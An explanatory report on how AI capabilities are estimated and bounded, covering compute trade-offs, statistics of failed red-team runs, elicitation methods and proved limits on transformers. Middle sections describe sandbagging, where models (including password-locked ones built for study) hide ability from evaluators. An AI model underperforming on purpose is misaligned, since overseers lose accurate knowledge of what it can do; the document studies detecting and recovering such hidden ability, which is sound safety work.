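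In an August 2026 analysis for MIRI, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla estimated that saving a factor of 10 in training compute costs a factor of about $10^{1.4}$, or 25, in inference compute. The method was:

1. Collect public benchmark results, with the number of tokens each model wrote and an estimate of its training compute.
2. Group the results by training compute, and divide each group into bands by token use.
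3. Average the ten best scores in each band, which gives a curve of score against tokens for each level of training compute.
4. Find where each curve reaches 70% on the GPQA Diamond science questions.

Models trained with about $10^{24}$ operations reached 70% with 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with $10^{25}$ reached it with 111,300. The token counts differ by a factor of 14, or $10^{1.16}$, so they don't support the published figure of 25.

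Both figures count tokens rather than operations, which probably overstates the extra inference compute needed, because models with less training compute tend to be smaller. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, following a common scaling rule, the larger model has about 3.2 times as many parameters. The smaller one would then need only 4.5 to 8 times as many operations. The models also come from different developers and dates, so differences in training recipes could account for part of the gap.

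The table lists this estimate with others, including Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates based on the programming results of AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs.

| Task | Extra inference for each tenfold saving in training | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, weak agents | 40 times | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Hex, strong agents | 5 times | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Programming, ten submissions allowed | 28 times | Villalobos and Atkinson |
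| Programming, unlimited submissions | 100 times | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 14 or 25 times, in tokens | MIRI |
| Reasoning about long documents | 10 times, in tokens | MIRI |

Unlimited submissions have the worst rate of exchange between inference and training compute, but they allow the largest total saving in training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that up to a million times as much inference could replace a thousand times as much training when checking an answer takes little compute. They have little confidence in this estimate because it extends their fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and because results on an easier set of mathematics problems leveled off.

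Inference compute becomes a poor substitute for training compute as the curve of score against inference tokens flattens. Suppose ten times as much training compute adds 14 points to a benchmark score. If ten times as many tokens add 10 points, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as many tokens to reach the same score. If ten times as many tokens add only 2 points, it needs $10^{14/2}$, or 10 million, times as many. Once the curve is completely flat, extra tokens can't make up for any reduction in training. MIRI's curves do flatten, but they leave out any gains from repeated sampling.

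The rate also differs between tasks for models from the same developer. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and training the larger one used about nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one, so the smaller model would fall further behind as both used more. On tau2-bench, which tests tool use in customer service, the smaller model gained more. Each gain is estimated from only two settings of reasoning effort, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

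*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) derives a related pattern from a simplified mathematical model. In the model, drawing more samples is a better use of compute than more training when the task is easy and the judge choosing among the samples is good, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

The type of training matters too. From the slopes of OpenAI's published curves for reinforcement learning and inference on the AIME mathematics contest, Toby Ord estimated that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, using a tenth as much reinforcement learning would require only about 3 times as much inference to compensate. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns against strong conclusions, since the curves have few points and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes.

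All these rates describe models that developers had already trained. A developer who plans for heavy inference from the start would train a different model. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, looked for the best choice by fixing both budgets. A model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations to generate each token, so an inference budget of $C_{\text{inf}}$ operations per token allows

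$$k=\frac{C_{\text{inf}}}{2N}$$

attempts of equal length. A budget of 140 billion operations allows one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model or 70 attempts by a 1-billion-parameter model.

Roberts and colleagues used results from 106 small models to predict that, when a model will make repeated attempts at a problem, the best choice is a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained such models, which outperformed conventionally trained ones with the same training and inference budgets. They measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, so the advantage depends on being able to recognize a correct answer. All the models had fewer than 1 billion parameters. If the result holds for larger models, exchange rates between training and inference compute measured on conventionally trained models understate how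 much capability a developer could get from a limited training budget by planning to use a lot of inference compute.

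## What failed attempts can show

When evaluators test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, repeated failures are reassuring, but they might still be due to bad luck. Statistics can put a limit on how much luck could explain. The model might also have failed because the test didn't bring out its full ability, and repeating the same test won't reveal that.

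### How much luck can explain

As with coverage, $n$ independent runs with success rate $p$ all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds for large $n$ because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 clean trials.

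| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of a success in 100 new attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

The last column is coverage, or pass@k, for 100 attempts. It is 95% in the row for 100 runs because of how the limit works: at that success rate, 100 runs all fail only 5% of the time. So an evaluator who sees $n$ failures can't rule out that a user making $n$ attempts would very probably succeed. To be 95% confident that a user making $k$ attempts has at most a chance $q$ of succeeding, the evaluator needs

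$$n=k\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

failures and no successes. For $q=10\%$, that is 28 times as many runs as the user makes. Even for $q=50\%$, it is more than four times as many.

Capability studies rarely come close to this on any single task. The AISI curves described earlier were based on five runs per task, and a model with a 10% success rate fails all five 59% of the time. The 45% limit also applies to one task at a time. If a model failed every run on 100 tasks and the evaluator wanted 95% confidence in all 100 limits at once, each limit would have to rise to 78%.

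A set of attempts with no successes is stronger evidence against a high success rate than against a low one. Kaur illustrates this with 520 prompts, the size of a well-known set of harmful requests. If none of them produces a harmful answer, the odds shift by a factor of about 14 toward a true rate of 0.5% rather than 1%, but by a factor of only 1.3 toward 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

### When it is safe to stop

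An evaluator can stop at the first genuine success, but the number of runs it took gives a poor estimate of the success rate, because a model that succeeds on its first run may fail on the next twenty.

Stopping after failures is also safe if the evaluator chose the number of runs in advance. Deciding whether to continue after seeing the results can raise the error rate. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model succeeds less than 5% of the time. The evaluator could plan on 59 runs with no successes, or 93 runs with at most one. Under either plan, a model with a true success rate of 5% would wrongly pass no more than 5% of the time. But if the evaluator starts with the 59-run plan and falls back on the 93-run plan after a success, that model will wrongly pass 7.5% of the time. Adding a further fallback of 124 runs with at most two successes raises the error to 9.3%.

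A sequential test, of the kind Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the evaluator check after every run. It keeps a running ratio of how well two success rates, say 1% and 5%, explain the results:

1. Start the ratio at 1.
2. After a failure, multiply it by $0.99/0.95$, or about 1.04.
3. After a success, multiply it by $0.01/0.05$, or 0.2.
4. Stop and report a rate below 5% if the ratio reaches 20.

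If the true rate is 5% or higher, the ratio has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the evaluator checks it. Allowing repeated checks makes the test somewhat longer. A model that never succeeds passes after 73 runs instead of 59, and one success raises the number of failures required to 112.

### Testing many settings at once

A developer may want to know a model's average error in each of many settings, such as different languages or groups of users. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove that if $m$ settings have nothing in common, estimating the average error in all of them to within $\varepsilon$ can take on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ queries. For 100 settings and a margin of 5 percentage points, $m/\varepsilon^2$ is 40,000, although the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it.

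In the proof, each setting has a single question, which the model gets wrong with probability either $\tfrac12+2\varepsilon$ or $\tfrac12-2\varepsilon$, chosen at random. Telling those two probabilities apart takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries, and the answers in one setting provide no information about the others. The bound applies to evaluators who choose each query based on earlier answers and stop querying a setting as soon as its results look clear, even if they only want to know the error rate in the worst setting.

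Fewer queries are enough when the settings overlap. The evaluator can then draw questions from one shared pool and reuse every answer, giving it more weight for settings where that question is common. If $p_i(z)$ is how often question $z$ comes up in setting $i$, and $q(z)$ is how often it comes up in the pool, the weight is $p_i(z)/q(z)$. The saving depends on how far these weights stray from 1 under the best possible pool:

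$$V=\min_q\max_i\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\!\left[\left(\frac{p_i(z)}{q(z)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

The number of queries needed is then on the order of $(1+V)\log(m/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. If each setting uses half the questions in a common pool, each equally often, every weight is 0 or 2 and $V$ is at most 1. Adding settings then requires few extra queries, because $m$ appears only inside the logarithm. With no overlap, $V$ is $m-1$ and sharing queries across settings no longer reduces the number needed.

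Claims about every possible input are much harder to support. In a second theorem, the same researchers consider a system that is correct everywhere except possibly on one block of consecutive inputs. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs. If the block contains 101 consecutive inputs and is placed at random, a billion queries would hit it at most about 9% of the time, so the tester usually can't tell the faulty system from a perfect one. Assuming the system is simple doesn't help, because a very small circuit can produce such a block.

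If a model fails on all but a few unusual prompts, an evaluator who doesn't know those prompts will probably see only failures.

### From one protocol to every protocol

Confidence limits describe the success rate under the protocol tested. A thousand times as many runs of GPT-4 Turbo under its first scaffold would only have made its 5% score on buffer overflows more precise, and a better scaffold would still have raised it to 71%. Barnett and Thiergart build their case against upper bounds on this problem. Their argument has five premises:

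1. Evaluators observe only what a model does under the protocols they try.
2. Better scaffolds, further training or new ways of interacting with the model can turn failures into successes.
3. No principled method shows when elicitation has reached the best the model can do.
4. A model can learn a missing skill from material in its context, so failing at each part of a dangerous task doesn't rule out success at the whole.
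5. A model may underperform on purpose.

They conclude that failing to elicit a capability is not, by itself, strong evidence that the model lacks it.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on the third, because a reliable way of checking elicitation would also catch many failures of the other kinds. For example, an evaluator could put the relevant manuals in the model's context and see whether it learns the missing skill. But Barnett and Thiergart deny that evaluators can know when they have done enough of this testing.

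*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalizes the premise about deliberate underperformance for the ability to tell things apart. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. Behavior alone therefore gives no upper bound unless the model cooperates. According to the paper, pushing the model harder doesn't change this, but using a more discerning evaluator can. The result applies to observing a model's behavior, and an evaluator who can also train the model may be able to remove the underperformance that way.

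### When the evaluator can outdo the user

If the worry is misuse, an upper bound has to cover only the protocols that the relevant users could find and have the resources to run. This makes $\Pi_B$, the set of permitted protocols, much smaller than if it included every conceivable protocol.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* develops this reply. A red team is a group that tries to get dangerous performance out of the model. If the team is at least as capable as the model's users, its best result is an upper bound on theirs. The post's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people and more skill than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model. No red team could match the whole open-source community, but the team can keep up with the terrorists by reading what that community publishes and repeating its tests as methods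 improve. This works only while the developer keeps control of the model and can respond to what the new tests find.

Barnett and Thiergart accept the argument in principle but doubt that current evaluations meet its conditions. A determined government might have more expertise than the evaluators. If the model's weights leak, attackers can also train it, and the evaluators lose one of their main advantages. The argument also doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human managed to bring out.

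To show that a large group of users will probably all fail, a red team needs much better methods than theirs. If a million users each make one attempt, a red team that is only as good as they are would need several million failures to show this, which is more attempts than a realistic red team can make. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes a less demanding requirement, that developers publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited them.

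Guidelines that ARC Evals (now METR) published in 2024 describe how a team might check whether its results understate what a system can do. Evaluators read the failed runs and separate real limitations, such as misunderstanding a technical concept, from spurious ones, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions. They fix the spurious failures and rerun those tasks, or simply count them as successes. If 30 of 100 runs failed because a tool crashed and the other 70 failed for real reasons, counting the crashes as successes gives a score of 30% instead of zero. This may overstate the system's ability, but an upper bound should err on the high side. The guidelines also suggest having a second team try to improve substantially on the first team's score. They describe all this as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and a second team's failure is evidence only about the ideas it tried.

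The other way to get an upper bound is to train the model on the task. According to Redwood Research, a developer who does this would have to argue that a model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, that the training penalizes underperformance, and that the penalty is enough to remove it.

Each of these claims can fail. If ten tasks are split evenly between training and testing, the only task on which the model underperforms may be in the test half. Training on human demonstrations penalizes underperformance only if the demonstrations are at least as good as what the model could do, and a model may do worse by copying people than by using methods that suit it. Graders have a similar problem if they can't recognize better work. These objections are strongest for models that exceed human ability, for which good demonstrations are hardest to get.

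### Planting an ability and trying to recover it

Researchers can test elicitation methods on models known to have a particular ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A model's performance with the password shows how well it can do, and the researchers tried to recover that performance without the password.

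| What the elicitation used | Hidden performance recovered |
|---|---|
| One good demonstration, on tasks with long answers | Often most of it |
| A few hundred good demonstrations, on multiple-choice questions | Most of it |
| Good demonstrations of criticizing faulty code | Only part |
| Demonstrations from a weaker model | Often only part, however many |
| Automatic scoring of answers, no good demonstrations | Most of it on some tasks, if the model's visible answers were good enough |
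| Automatic scoring, starting from random text | None |

Good demonstrations had surprisingly broad effects. Training on one category of mathematics problem recovered performance on the others, and training on either mathematics or programming could unlock the other subject. Training on subjects that were not locked was much less effective.

Reinforcement learning did worse when the model rarely produced a correct answer. On the mathematics problems, the locked models imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that was very bad at them, so few of their answers could be rewarded during training. This matters for real evaluations because people turn to automatic scoring when they lack good demonstrations.

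These models had about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers added the lock after the original training. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that the models' hidden abilities may have been unusually easy to bring out, because they had trained the models specifically to perform well on the same tasks.

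*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. One team prepared five models, two of which were hiding ability, and another team had to find out which ones were. In 160 person-hours, without permission to train the models, the investigators classified one of the five correctly. They relied heavily on prompting, which improved one of the two underperforming models less than it improved some of the honest ones. After another 80 hours in which they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

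Recovering the hidden ability was easier than identifying which models had it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task brought both underperforming models to at least their full performance, although the investigators ran out of time to try this on one of them during the game, and that result came afterward. Training on demonstrations of different tasks didn't reliably recover the ability, and training the models not to refuse requests recovered none of it.

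The single demonstration also raised models' scores above their hidden ability. One of the underperforming models gained 35 percentage points on a set of security exercises, although the password added only 13. An honest model gained 10 points on science questions. These extra gains make it harder to identify the dishonest models, but they are much less of a problem for an upper bound, because an estimate that is too high is still a valid bound.

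How much can a failure show after this kind of training? It depends on how often the method works when the ability is present. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking that a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it, and uses a method that recovers the ability with probability $r$ if it is there. After the method fails, the probability that the model has the ability is

$$\frac{1-r}{2-r}$$

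With $r=0.9$, one failure lowers the probability from 50% to 9%. In a similar calculation, Kaur finds that a single result from a sharply discriminating test can provide as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a rare harm. The best use of planted abilities is to estimate $r$.

The estimates are still very rough. Two recoveries in two attempts are compatible, at the 95% level, with a recovery rate as low as 22%, since $0.22^2$ is about 0.05. At that rate, a failed attempt would lower the probability only from 50% to 44%. Both models also came from the same base model, so they are not really independent.

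Even many successful recoveries would not show that planted abilities resemble natural ones. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that if a planted ability is trivial to bring out, success shows only that it was poorly hidden and gives little reason to trust the method on harder cases. The paper therefore introduces models that are more resistant to both prompting and training. Recovery rates on such models would be more informative, as long as a password or some other check still shows that the ability is there.

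### Estimating the best untried prompt

Most evaluators can't train the models they test, so they have to search for better prompts. If later prompts bring smaller and smaller gains, extrapolating from those gains may not reliably predict the score that the best prompt would get.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) includes a method for doing this, but the bound in its title concerns how well one language model can convey a concept to another in words as both become more capable. The researchers studied 1,270 concepts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and found 65 for which communication seemed to level off early. This result does not establish a limit on how well a model can program or answer questions.

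The part that bears on elicitation is an earlier step, which estimates how well a model could do on a benchmark with the best prompt. It treats a prompt as a collection of short instructions:

1. Collect candidate instructions by searching the web, asking a language model for suggestions and taking apart prompts from earlier searches.
2. Add them to the prompt in order of how much each one helps, and record the score as the prompt grows.
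3. Estimate how many useful instructions the search has missed.
4. Fit a curve to the scores and extend it to cover the missing instructions.

The third step borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed. If the search found $S$ different instructions, $f_1$ of them exactly once and $f_2$ exactly twice, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=S+\frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}$$

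When a search finds many instructions only once, it has probably missed many others. For example, if a search found 60 instructions, 20 of them once and 9 twice, the estimated total would be 79, so about 19 would be missing.

The fitted curve has the form $a-bk^{-c}$, where $k$ is the number of instructions in the prompt and $a$ is the ceiling. On six benchmarks, it predicted scores four to eight instructions ahead with a median error of about 2 percentage points. But $a$ was a poor ceiling, since later prompts from the same search scored above it in 27% of the checks, and a 95% upper limit should be exceeded in only 5%. On two of the benchmarks, they scored above it in more than half of the checks.

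Spangher and colleagues then required the ceiling to be at least as high as the best score already seen, and fitted it only to longer stretches of data. With these changes, later prompts exceeded the ceiling 2.4% of the time over the next eight instructions. But on five of the six benchmarks the new ceiling was the best score so far, so the method predicted no gain from anything untried.

The estimate of how many instructions the search missed is also unreliable. The formula tends to underestimate the total, and an upper bound must not be too low. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, the estimated total was 337. It ranged from 159 to 498 depending on which search run the researchers left out, and rose to 1,061 when a stronger model suggested the instructions. Instructions that the search found only once improved the HotpotQA score by 2.7 points,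 compared with 0.4 for those it found at least three times, so the ones it never found may improve the score by more than the curve assumes.

The researchers say their ceiling applies only to continued searching with the same methods, not to all possible prompts. In their own results, the score depended heavily on the search method. An existing prompt optimizer called GEPA raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on HotpotQA to 53% with 2,400 calls to the model, and to only 57% with 16,700. The new search reached 64% with the same 16,700 calls. GEPA's progress had therefore slowed well below a score that the same model could reach with a different prompt.

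## Proved limits on a single pass through a transformer

A mathematical proof, unlike a search for better prompts, can cover every prompt and every possible setting of a model's weights. Many proofs about language models concern what a transformer, the standard design for these models, can compute in one pass, which produces a single token.

### A fixed number of steps in sequence

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates the lists in a series of layers. Each layer has two steps. The first, attention, computes a weighted average of information from other positions for every position. The second processes the result at each position separately. The transformer computes all positions in parallel and uses the final list at the last position to determine the next token.

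The number of layers in a transformer doesn't depend on the input. Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, has 28 layers whether it reads ten tokens or ten thousand. A longer input adds more arithmetic in parallel, but no more sequential steps. One pass may therefore be too short for a task where each step uses the previous result and the number of steps grows with the input. The model gets more sequential steps only by writing a token and reading it in the next pass.

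Complexity theorists study this limit with circuits, networks of gates that each turn some bits into one bit. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. The class $\mathrm{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits can solve under three conditions:

- The depth stays the same for inputs of every length.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length.
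- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Apart from NOT, each can take any number of inputs.

Majority gates make it possible to count, so a circuit built from them can solve parity, the problem of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s. One row of majority gates, with some constant inputs added, tests whether there is at least one 1, at least two, at least three and so on. More gates then check whether the count is exactly one, exactly three or any other odd number. The circuit's depth is the same for strings of any length.

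Attention needs only operations of this kind. If $v_j$ is the information at position $j$ and $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant it is to position $i$, then position $i$ receives

$$y_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\,v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

Computing attention takes multiplications, exponentials, sums over all positions and a division. Chiang (2024) shows in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* that fixed-depth circuits with majority gates can do each of these operations. If one layer takes depth $c$, $L$ layers take depth $cL$, which doesn't grow with the input length, so a whole pass is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$.

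William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had already proved this for log-precision transformers, which store each value in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Chiang extended the result to far higher precision, so storing values more exactly would not remove the limit.

The proofs below also use one class on either side of $\mathrm{TC}^0$:

| Class | Gates | Depth | Examples of what it can do |
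|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{AC}^0$ | AND, OR, NOT | Fixed | Add two numbers |
| $\mathrm{TC}^0$ | The same, plus majority | Fixed | Count, sort, multiply, divide |
| $\mathrm{NC}^1$ | AND, OR, NOT, with at most two inputs each | Grows with the logarithm of the input length | Evaluate any logical formula |

Mathematicians have proved that $\mathrm{AC}^0$ circuits can't compute parity, so $\mathrm{TC}^0$ is strictly more powerful. Most complexity theorists believe that $\mathrm{NC}^1$ is more powerful still, but nobody has proved it.

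### One layer and two lookups

Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each person in a group and the profession of each mother, then asks for the profession of John's mother. Answering requires function composition, which here means looking up John's mother, $g(x)$, and then her profession, $f(g(x))$. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that a single transformer layer can't do this reliably once the lists are long enough.

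Let each function map $n$ items to $n$ items. The layer has $H$ attention heads, which are separate attention computations running in parallel. Each head outputs $d$ numbers, stored with $p$ bits each. The layer must sometimes fail if

$$H(d+1)p<n\log_2 n$$

The proof imagines three people who hold different parts of the prompt:

1. Faye knows $f$, Grace knows $g$, and Xavier knows $x$ and must give the answer. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other.
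2. Grace can tell Xavier the value of $g(x)$. He then needs $f$ at that one point, but Faye doesn't know which point it is, so her message has to describe all of $f$.
3. There are $n^n$ possible functions, so a full description takes $n\log_2 n$ bits. If Faye sends fewer, two different functions must produce the same message, and Xavier will be wrong about one of them for some question.
4. The three could run the transformer layer together. Attention adds up contributions from different tokens, so Faye can total the contributions from her part of the prompt and send only the totals. For each head, that is $d$ numbers for the top of the fraction and one for the bottom, or $H(d+1)p$ bits altogether.

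If the layer always answered correctly, Faye would have described $f$ in fewer bits than a description requires.

A layer of Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 heads with 128 numbers each, at 16 bits per number. Faye's message would be $28\times129\times16=57{,}792$ bits, and $n\log_2 n$ exceeds that at about 4,700 items. For random functions, the theorem also shows that the layer is wrong at least $R/(3n\log_2 n)$ of the time, where $R=n\log_2 n-H(d+1)p$. With 10,000 items, that is 19%, so no choice of weights could make one layer of this size more than 81% accurate. This lower bound on the error never exceeds one third, however long the lists are.

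This limit applies to a single layer, so it does not constrain language models, which have dozens. Such a layer has to collect the facts before it has identified which one is needed. Peng and colleagues point out that the same difficulty affects even one lookup, such as "where was Einstein born?", if the answer must appear at the final token. With a second layer, the model can first identify the person at that position and then retrieve the birthplace.

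### Several layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit for several layers that doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. Their task is a series of $L$ lookups, each of which uses the previous result. A transformer with $L$ layers fails at it whenever

$$Hdp\le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $n$ is now the length of the prompt. A much smaller model can do the task with $L+1$ layers, or with one layer if it writes out $L$ intermediate steps. The proof relies on a feature of nearly all current language models, that each position can use only the tokens up to that point. For transformers in which every position sees the whole input, a similar proof would amount to a breakthrough on long-standing problems about circuits.

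The inequality holds only for prompts of at least $(Hdp)^{2^{4L}}$ tokens. For two layers as wide as Qwen-2.5-7B's, that is about $10^{1218}$ tokens. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates a length of about $10^{10^{34}}$ for all 28 layers. The theorem proves that an extra layer can greatly increase what a transformer can compute, but it gives no upper bound for any prompt that could exist.

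### The ceiling of a task

Showing that a model must sometimes fail isn't enough to bound its score, since it might fail on one input in a billion. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CEILING OF A TASK*, therefore ask how accurate a fixed-depth circuit can be on average. For inputs $x$ of length $n$ with correct answers $y(x)$, the ceiling is

$$\text{ceiling}_n(d,s)=\max_{C}\;\Pr\big[C(x)=y(x)\big]$$

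where the maximum is over all circuits $C$ with majority gates, depth at most $d$ and at most $n^s$ gates. The depth and size need limits because, for any one input length, a large enough circuit could simply store every answer.

Any transformer that makes a fixed number of passes is equivalent to one of these circuits, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling for the corresponding $d$ and $s$, however its developers trained it. This covers more protocols than a single direct answer:

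- Adding filler tokens doesn't help, because their content is fixed in advance and the model can process them all in parallel.
- A diffusion model, which fills in a whole text over several rounds, has the same limit if the number of rounds doesn't grow with the input.
- Taking a vote among a fixed number of one-pass answers also leaves the depth fixed.

### Multiplying rearrangements of five objects

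The main example in the study is a sequence of rearrangements. Suppose five objects start in the order ABCDE. One move brings the third object to the front and shifts the first two one place to the right, which gives CABDE. A second move does the same within the last three places, giving CAEBD. If the second move comes first, the result is EABCD instead. The order of the moves matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough to find the result.

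The group $A_5$ consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Multiplying its elements means carrying out one rearrangement after another, and the task is to name the single rearrangement equivalent to a sequence of $n$ of them. Multiplying the elements one at a time takes $n-1$ steps. It is faster to multiply neighboring pairs in parallel, then pairs of the results, and so on, which takes three rounds for eight elements and ten for 1,024. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the sequence, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

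For large $n$, the highest possible accuracy on this task is 1/60, the same as guessing, provided that $\mathrm{TC}^0$ and $\mathrm{NC}^1$ are different. One part of the proof rewrites any problem in $\mathrm{NC}^1$ as a product of elements of $A_5$, so a fixed-depth circuit that always found the product could solve everything in $\mathrm{NC}^1$.

The second part shows that a circuit that did slightly better than chance on random sequences would be just as powerful. Replacing each element $g_i$ with $h_{i-1}^{-1}g_ih_i$, where the $h$'s are random elements, turns any given sequence into a random one. Neighboring $h$'s cancel, so only the first and last affect the product, and their effect is easy to undo. Running the circuit on many randomized versions of any sequence in parallel and combining the results would therefore give the right answer.

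Other groups have different ceilings. The order of turns doesn't matter for a dial with 60 positions, so a circuit can add them up. The table compares the ceilings with the accuracy of small four-layer transformers that He and colleagues trained to answer in one pass, on sequences of 128 elements.

| Group | Guessing | Ceiling | Trained transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns of a 60-position dial | 1/60 | 1 | 1 |
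| Even rearrangements of four objects, plus turns of a 5-position dial | 1/60 | 1 | 1/4 |
| All 120 rearrangements of five objects | 1/120 | 1/60 | About 1/60 |
| $A_5$ | 1/60 | 1/60 | About 1/60 |

For all 120 rearrangements, a circuit can count how many elements in the sequence are odd, which rules out half the answers and doubles the chance of guessing correctly. In the second row, a better circuit exists, but training didn't find it. A trained model's failure is therefore weak evidence of an upper bound, even in a controlled experiment.

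### Erasing the written steps

When He and colleagues trained small transformers to write the running product after each element, the models always found the product in $A_5$, at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written products with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. In models that had also gone through reinforcement learning, it fell from 71–80% to the same level.

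These drops agree with the theorem but are weak evidence for it, because erasing the steps also reduced models to guessing on the 60-position dial, where the ceiling is 100%. Training does not require a model to learn to work without its earlier products if it can always read them.

The models that answered in one pass provide a better test. During training, they received the correct running product at every position, so they didn't lack guidance. On $A_5$, they tracked the product correctly only for the first part of a sequence:

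| Layers | Elements tracked |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

Each doubling of the depth multiplied the number of elements by almost four. If that continued, a 64-layer model trained on this task could track several thousand elements in one pass. The experiment supports the idea that depth limits sequential work, but suggests that the limit for a large model could be high.

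The researchers gave the same task in words to Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The largest found the product of four elements 62% of the time after writing out its reasoning, and 1% of the time when filler replaced the reasoning. The proved limit can't explain this drop, since a two-layer network tracked eight elements. On the 60-position dial, the largest Qwen model's accuracy fell from 60% to 1%, although He and colleagues had expected almost no drop there. The Qwen models worked through the sequence step by step in writing, whether or not the task required it.

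On mathematics benchmarks, the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with filler and made it answer immediately. Four open models lost 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Qwen3-32B, the only one tested on the AIME contests, lost 82 points on the 2024 problems and 69 on the 2025 ones.

Nobody knows the ceilings of these benchmarks, so the losses show only how much these models rely on their written reasoning. A model trained to answer directly may need less of it. The reasoning also usually contains the answer. When Qwen3-32B kept the first half of its reasoning on AIME 2024, it got 33% of the problems right, and the correct answer already appeared in 38% of those halves. Shuffling the sentences lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any benchmark, so the final pass seems mostly to find the answer in the text and copy it.

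### Whether ordinary benchmarks show the pattern

Removing a model's reasoning creates a situation that is rare in training. Kurtulush used a gentler method, asking models either to answer directly or to reason first. The study tested three models without built-in reasoning on five common benchmarks. Direct answers were limited to 32 tokens on most benchmarks, 64 on MATH and 256 on the programming tasks, while answers with reasoning could use up to 2,048. The table gives the range across the three models.

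| Benchmark | Answering directly | Reasoning first | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 14–40% | 74–94% | +54 to +68 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5–32% | 63–87% | +55 to +68 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 69–82% | 71–84% | +2 to +5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 82–95% | 86–95% | 0 to +3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 52–74% | 46–85% | −29 to +23 |

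Written reasoning helped most where a solution takes several dependent steps. On GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-32B answered 54% of one-step problems correctly without written reasoning, 18% of those with four to six steps, and 7% of those with seven or more, though only 14 problems were that long. With reasoning, accuracy stayed between 91% and 98%. Direct-answer accuracy on MATH showed a similar decline, from 46% to 15%. The paper also reports a decline on HumanEval, but it isn't reliable because those figures average about 16%, while the paper's main results give 62% for the same model and condition.

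All three models did slightly better on MMLU with reasoning. This contradicted one of the predictions Kurtulush had registered before finishing the experiment, that reasoning would bring no improvement because extra tokens would only add noise. The large gains in mathematics remained at 60 to 65 points on versions of GSM8K with different names and numbers, so memorized answers don't explain them.

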